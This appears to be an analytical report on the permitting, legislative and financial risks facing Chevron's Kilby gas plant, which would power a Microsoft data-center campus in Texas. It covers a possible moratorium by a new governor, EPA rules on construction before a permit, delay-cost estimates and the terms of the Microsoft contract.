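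She can also appoint new PUC members as seats open and choose the chair. Her choices affect Kilby only if the plant or the campus seeks a grid connection.

A developer might be more willing to sue her than to sue Abbott, since her pause could last longer. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals would be the main appeals court for such a case, because it hears most appeals involving state agencies and those from the business courts. Scott reports that Democrats won all three of its contested seats. The judges may still rule for a developer, but Chevron could not have counted on a quick victory even before the election.

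### What the legislature could pass, and how soon

The new legislature will be divided. Downey (2026), in *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*, projected a Democratic majority of 83 to 67 in the House if the results of 4 November held. Republicans kept the Senate, where Vikki Goodwin, the Democrat who beat Patrick, will preside, but Republican senators were expected to consider new rules that would limit her powers.

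Any protections that end the moratorium must therefore pass a Republican Senate. The tax break is the easiest subject to agree on. On 10 November Senator Joan Huffman, a Republican who has led the finance committee, announced a bill to repeal the exemptions, as KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026) reports. The Texas constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so the repeal may need a companion bill there. That should not be hard to find, because Democrats control the House.

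Repeal would hurt Microsoft more than Chevron. The state sales tax is 6.25 percent, so Microsoft would pay an extra $62.5 million on each $1 billion of taxable equipment. A 2-gigawatt campus can easily hold $40 billion of equipment, on which the tax would be $2.5 billion, about eleven times the school-tax reduction Chevron is seeking. The actual amount would depend on how much Microsoft had already bought and whether the legislature let existing projects keep the exemption. Microsoft would still have to pay for Kilby's capacity under its contract, so repeal should not directly change Chevron's return.

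A rule on union labor would be harder to pass and could matter more to Chevron. If it covered the power plant, the developers might have to renegotiate their construction contracts or change builders, but Kilby could fall outside a rule that covered only "data center operators." Senate Republicans have little reason to support a union labor rule, and it could hold up a wider deal.

The calendar limits how fast any of this can happen. Texas legislators meet in regular session for 140 days every two years.

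| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2026 | TCEQ's commissioners are due to vote on Kilby |
| 12 January 2027 | The legislature meets |
| 19 January | Hinojosa takes office |
| 12 March | Deadline for filing most bills |
| 31 May | Last day of the regular session |
| 20 June | Last day for the governor to sign or veto bills |
| 30 August | Most new laws can take effect |
| 31 August | Paup's term at TCEQ ends |

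For the first 60 days of the session, the two chambers normally vote only on subjects that the governor has declared an emergency. Hinojosa could declare data centers an emergency and get a law by March, if the Senate cooperated. A law takes effect immediately only if two thirds of each chamber vote for it, which means 100 representatives and 21 senators. House Democrats would need at least 17 Republicans to join them. Getting those votes is realistic for ending a tax break but much less realistic for a union rule.

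Scott says Kelly Keel, who ran TCEQ when Abbott ordered the permit pause, now heads the Texas Association of Business. Keel sees the session as the real test of whether the Democrats will be pragmatic about the economy. For Kilby, a more specific test will be whether Hinojosa declares data centers an emergency in her first weeks, which would probably mean she wants a short moratorium.

### Whether a permit issued in December would be safe

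An air permit issued by TCEQ before 19 January would probably survive a new moratorium. Hinojosa has promised to stop approvals, but the developers would already have theirs. TCEQ would normally need a legal ground to revoke the permit, such as a serious violation or false information in the application, and a change of governor is not one. It would also have to give Energy Forge One a chance to contest the decision.

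TCEQ suspended 17 construction approvals in October, but it had apparently issued them by mistake during the pause. Kilby's permit would follow a 14-month review and a public vote, with no pause in force, so a court would be much more likely to protect it.

Opponents who lose a vote on the permit can ask the commissioners to reconsider, usually within about 25 days, and the commissioners can take several more weeks to answer. A request filed in early January could easily still be pending when Hinojosa takes office. The same three commissioners would decide it, so a reversal is unlikely, but a cautious lender may want to wait for their answer.

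The legislature has more power here than the governor. It could pass new rules on water, noise or reporting that apply to plants that already have permits. Canceling a permit outright would be difficult because the Texas constitution forbids retroactive laws, though courts have allowed some retroactive laws when the public interest was strong enough.

Even if the plant's air permit is safe, a moratorium could stop construction permits for Microsoft's campus, which is a data center by any definition, or permits for any backup generators there. Chevron could then build the plant, but its only customer could not finish the buildings that use the power. Microsoft would presumably still owe the capacity payments once the plant was ready, unless the contract excuses it when the state blocks the campus. Chevron's lawyers will know whether it does, and its directors should want to find out before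 they vote.

Another design change at Kilby, like the one that apparently added 41 small turbines, could require an amended permit from TCEQ. The plant will also need a separate federal operating permit, although developers can usually start running a plant while TCEQ reviews that application.

### What a missed vote would mean

If the commissioners put off their vote by five weeks or more, Kilby would still be without a permit when Hinojosa takes office. If she then imposed a moratorium immediately, it could stop Kilby for much longer than Abbott's 53-day permit pause did. The moratorium would last 132 days if she lifted it when the session ends on 31 May, or 223 days if she waited until the new laws took effect on 30 August.

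The legislature might also fail to pass anything she accepts. She could then call a special session, which lasts up to 30 days and deals only with subjects the governor chooses. Or she could keep the moratorium indefinitely, since the next regular session is not until January 2029. The longer the moratorium lasted, the better a developer's chances in court would be, because state law requires TCEQ to decide on applications within a reasonable time.

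A hearing before a judge would by itself delay the permit until late summer 2027 or beyond, so a moratorium that ended on 31 May might add no further delay. The larger risk would come when the case returned to the commissioners for a final vote. By September, Hinojosa could have chosen one of them, and TCEQ would be applying whatever the legislature had passed.

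## What the developers can do while they wait, and what waiting costs

Chevron and Joulent can prepare the site, sign contracts and pay for equipment before TCEQ issues the air permit, but they can't lay foundations for the turbines. The table shows their main choices in early December 2026.

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback | Taken at Kilby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Puts no more money at risk | Price offers and delivery dates may lapse | Only for the full commitment |
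| Do early earthworks | Saves time later at a fairly low cost | Has no value at any other site | Yes, by 1 October (Stan) |
| Sign construction contracts that take effect with the permit | Fixes a price and reserves a builder | The builder will charge for holding both | Contracts nearly ready on 1 October; no report that they depend on the permit |
| Pay for turbines | Keeps a place in the factory queue | Ties up large sums | Reserved around the start of 2025 (Blum); later payments not public |
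| Commit in full | Lets every supplier start at once | Risks the largest loss | Very probably not by 2 December |
| Change the site or design | Might avoid a local obstacle | Restarts or lengthens the permit review | Design apparently changed during the review; site unchanged |

The developers have combined the cheaper choices, which makes sense while the permit is uncertain. Spending on turbines is also safer than spending at the Pecos site, because Chevron could use the turbines elsewhere. Gustavson told Blum that "everyone wants to talk to us" since the Microsoft deal. He named the Rockies, the Eagle Ford region of South Texas, Ohio, Illinois and Indiana as possible places for more plants.

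Moving Kilby itself to one of those places would be a poor way to save time. The law firm Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) says that a federal air review often takes a year or more, so an application filed elsewhere in January 2027 might produce a permit in 2028. The new site also would not be next to Microsoft's land.

Kilby is too large to stay under an emissions threshold and avoid the long review, and smaller plants that do this risk legal challenges. Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, describes a VoltaGrid permit that limits nitrogen oxides to 49.97 tons a year, just under the 50-ton threshold in that area. In July, three environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue.

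Portable turbines could supply some early power if Kilby is delayed. EPA is considering whether to treat some of them as mobile equipment, which could make them easier to permit, according to an environmental lawyer quoted by Harder. But the agency has acknowledged concerns about air quality where many run together, and Elon Musk's xAI is already in court over such turbines near Memphis. There is no report that Chevron or Microsoft plans to use them.

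Staying off the grid has a small regulatory advantage. In July 2026, the EPA issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program does not apply to plants without a connection to the public grid (EPA, 2026). The program requires power plants to monitor their emissions continuously and hold an allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emit. Kilby would emit little sulfur dioxide for its size, so the exemption would mostly save paperwork. Connecting to the grid later might end the exemption.

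### What the rules allow before a permit

The federal Clean Air Act forbids companies from constructing a major source of pollution without a permit, but Congress did not define when construction starts. EPA set a definition in a December 1978 memo and put it into its regulations in 1980, according to the agency's proposal to change the rule, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). New Source Review is the general name for federal air permits of this kind, including the PSD permit that Kilby needs.

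Under the existing rule, a company without a permit may plan the project, sign contracts, order equipment, clear and grade the land, and store materials there. It may not begin permanent work on an "emissions unit," which is any part of the plant that emits pollution. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) lists building supports, foundations and underground pipework as examples of the banned work.

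The earthworks at Pecos are therefore allowed if they consist of clearing and leveling. Deep digging would be riskier. In 1993 EPA decided that excavation and a retaining wall at a Georgia-Pacific site had to wait for the permit, because the work was costly, permanent and an integral part of the project. Nothing in Stan's article, which mentions only "early earthworks," suggests that the developers have begun work that must wait for the permit.

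Texas law also requires a permit before construction begins on a plant that may pollute the air. A 2019 state law lets a company that is amending an existing permit build at its own risk once TCEQ has prepared a draft permit, as far as federal law allows. Kilby has a draft permit but is a new plant, so the exception does not apply. It could apply later if Energy Forge One changed the design after receiving its permit.

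EPA took a looser view of the federal rule in a September 2025 letter to Maricopa County, Arizona, which had asked about a factory planned by the chipmaker TSMC. EPA said the county could let TSMC put up the outer structure of a building before getting a permit, as long as the company did not install polluting equipment or lay that equipment's foundations and underground pipes. The letter left the decision to the county, and it doesn't bind TCEQ. This approach would also do little to help a gas plant, because most of the difficult construction is for the turbines.

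In May 2026 EPA proposed to write a similar distinction into its regulations. EPA (2026) said that companies could build "certain cement pads and wiring, piping, and associated support structures" before obtaining a major permit. The proposed text would also allow excavation, paving and office buildings. A concrete pad would qualify only if it had no features made specifically for polluting equipment, such as anchor bolts positioned to fit a particular machine.

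Under that rule, the developers could dig, bring water and electricity to the site, build offices and pour general-purpose slabs. They would still need the permit before building a turbine foundation, which has to match the machine it holds. The change might save them some weeks, but they could not install a turbine any earlier.

The rule was still a proposal on 10 September 2026, according to Harder, so a developer would need to check whether EPA has since finalized it. Texas would probably have to change its own rules too. Relying on a new federal rule also carries legal risk because, as EPA acknowledges, no federal court has settled where the limit is under the Clean Air Act.

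Critics of the proposal say early construction would put pressure on regulators, as Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits* argues. EPA used to agree, and warned in 1978 that a refused permit could leave a half-built "white elephant." It now argues that Congress wanted to control emissions, not to stop companies from taking financial risks. The critics have a point, since any agency would find it harder to refuse a plant with $1 billion of concrete and steel in place. But this pressure would probably change little at Kilby, because TCEQ seldom refuses large gas plants.

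Breaking the existing rule would be too risky for Chevron. Federal penalties can exceed $100,000 a day, and a court can order Chevron to stop work. Even if EPA did not enforce the rule, environmental groups could sue.

### What a delay costs

A delay costs money even if nothing goes wrong at the site, because the developers have already spent money that is not yet earning anything. Neither company has published the amount, so this example uses assumptions:

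- Money already spent (assumption): $1 billion.
- Cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect (assumption): 10 percent.
- Extra charges from builders and suppliers (assumption): none.

A year's delay then costs $1 billion × 10% = $100 million. A delay of 53 days, the length of the permit pause, costs $100 million × 53/365, or about $14.5 million. The next table adds two possible lengths for a moratorium under the new governor and a higher cost of capital, close to the return Chevron is seeking.

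| Assumed delay | Cost at 10% | Cost at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 53 days | $14.5 million | $21.8 million |
| 132 days, to the end of the 2027 session | $36.2 million | $54.2 million |
| 223 days, to the date most new laws take effect | $61.1 million | $91.6 million |
| One year | $100 million | $150 million |

These costs are proportional to the money spent, so if the developers had spent $500 million, every figure would be half as large.

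The table leaves out the profit that Chevron would receive later than planned. To estimate it, assume again that the plant costs $7 billion and earns $1.12 billion a year for 20 years. At a 10 percent cost of capital, that income is worth about $9.5 billion on the day the plant starts. With $1 billion already spent, $6 billion of spending remains. A one-year delay pushes back both the income and the remaining spending, so it costs about

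($9.5 billion − $6 billion) × (1 − 1/1.10) ≈ $320 million.

This includes the cost of the idle $1 billion. The same method gives about $48 million for 53 days. So a delay that moves the whole project back could cost roughly three times as much as the table shows.

If the first turbines still start on the original date, the developers lose none of this, because their money starts earning when they had planned. They might pay for overtime or faster shipping to catch up, but the pause may still have cost them very little, even if it moved the investment decision into 2027.

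### When committing early would pay

Chevron could try to avoid these costs by committing in full before it has a permit. Suppose this would save $150 million if the permit arrived, but lose $1 billion if it never did. Both figures are assumptions. The $1 billion includes only what Chevron would lose by committing early, not what it has already spent.

If *p* is the chance that the permit fails, *S* the saving and *L* the loss, committing early pays on average only when

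(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *S* / (*S* + *L*).

With these numbers the limit is 150/1,150, or about 13 percent. The table shows the limit for other assumed amounts.

| Assumed saving | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 9.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| $150 million | 23.1% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| $300 million | 37.5% | 23.1% | 13.0% |

The risk Chevron can accept depends only on the ratio of its potential loss to the saving from committing early. If Chevron could resell its turbines or move them to another project, it would lose less and could accept more risk. But the saving is probably well under $150 million, because an early commitment would not let the builder start on the turbine foundations. It would mainly secure prices and delivery dates, many of which the developers can secure with smaller payments.

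A late permit is also more likely than a refusal. Suppose committing early would save Chevron $150 million if the permit came on time, but lose it $100 million if the permit came a year late and $1 billion if the permit failed. With a 2 percent chance of failure, committing early would still pay on average unless the chance of that delay was above about 51 percent. If the saving was only $50 million, the limit would fall to about 19 percent. The chance of a hearing or a moratorium could plausibly be that high if the commissioners put off their vote.

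In early December, Chevron would have little reason to risk $1 billion on the outcome of the permit vote, because the commissioners are due to vote on 16 December. Waiting from 5 December until the vote would cost about $10 million on the assumptions above if it delayed first power by the same 11 days, and little or nothing if it did not.

If TCEQ approves the permit, the remaining danger is that a court or the legislature undoes it. Chevron could then commit before the end of the year or wait a few weeks to see whether opponents sue. The permit would not expire in the meantime, because federal rules normally give a company 18 months to start construction. A permit issued on 16 December would last until June 2028. Signing a construction contract that would be very expensive to cancel also counts as starting construction.

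### Whether a decision in 2027 still allows power in 2028

When the plant first delivers power depends more on when the builder can start the turbine foundations than on when Chevron makes its investment decision. A decision in December 2026 would do almost nothing to speed up construction if TCEQ had not yet issued the permit. Once the permit is issued, Chevron could pay for the foundations out of a limited budget while its directors consider the rest of the investment, so waiting until February 2027 to decide would cause no delay.

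The US Energy Information Administration has assumed in its national forecasts that a plant with simple gas turbines takes about two years to build, and that a combined-cycle plant, which also has steam turbines, takes about three. Kilby's first turbines could enter service sooner because the developers have reserved the machines and prepared at least part of the site. For the first few, 12 to 18 months seems reasonable, though 12 would require nearly everything to go well.

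The original schedule that Bloomberg reported in November 2025 was about as fast, though Chevron never had to prove that it could meet it. A decision by the end of March 2026 would have left 9 to 21 months before first power in 2027.

The next table gives the latest date on which work on the turbine foundations could start.

| Assumed building time | First power on 1 January 2028 | First power by 30 June 2028 | First power by 31 December 2028 |
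|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 January 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| 18 months | 1 July 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| 24 months | 1 January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The public target is loose enough to allow some delay. Chevron said in June that it anticipated first power "in 2028," so starting as late as December 2028 would still meet the target. Droog's phrase "by 2028" could mean the start of that year, but that date was already nearly impossible to meet when he used the phrase in October.

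Suppose TCEQ issues the permit on 16 December but the builder does nothing until 22 February 2027, which is Chevron's original deadline plus the 53-day pause. If the work then takes 18 months, the first turbines would run in late August 2028. If a moratorium held up the permit until 31 May 2027, they would run at the end of November 2028, with one month to spare. If a hearing delayed the permit until September 2027, they would not run until March 2029 unless the builder finished in less than 18 months.

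So Chevron can probably still deliver first power in 2028 if foundation work starts by about the end of June 2027. If it starts between July and December, Chevron would need an unusually quick builder. A start in 2028 would almost certainly be too late.

Turbine delivery may hold up the plant more than the permit does. If the factory plans to deliver the first turbine in the spring of 2028, for example, finishing its foundation in 2027 would not make the plant produce power any sooner. Developers also wait years for large transformers and switches, although Chevron says the GE Vernova equipment includes "associated electrical infrastructure." The delivery dates are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much delay the schedule can absorb.

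The combined-cycle units would take longer, but they could come in the later phases. A short delay to the first turbines need not delay the last ones if the builder can work on several phases at once.

### Deadlines and exit rights in the Microsoft contract

Public statements about the Microsoft contract give a target date for first power but no binding deadline. Investing Daily quotes Chevron as saying that first power "is anticipated in 2028" and that the agreement is a milestone toward the investment decision. The publication adds that the date assumes no delay in permitting, construction or licensing. Companies use words like "anticipated" for forecasts, and the deadline in the contract could be months later.

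The penalties and exit dates are not public either. In large power contracts, a developer typically pays a fixed sum for each day of delay, up to a limit, and the customer can end the contract if the delay continues past a final date. A force majeure clause might give Chevron extra time because of Abbott's pause, but Chevron might have to show that the pause delayed the plant.

The full contract may never become public. US securities rules require companies to file some important contracts, but a $7 billion project is small for Chevron, and companies can often remove prices and other sensitive terms from what they file.

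Microsoft would have little reason to leave over a delay of a few months, because a new supplier that ordered large turbines now would probably not receive them before 2030. But if Microsoft decided it needed fewer data centers, a missed deadline might let it escape 20 years of payments cheaply, so the deadline matters to Chevron even while Microsoft is eager for the power.
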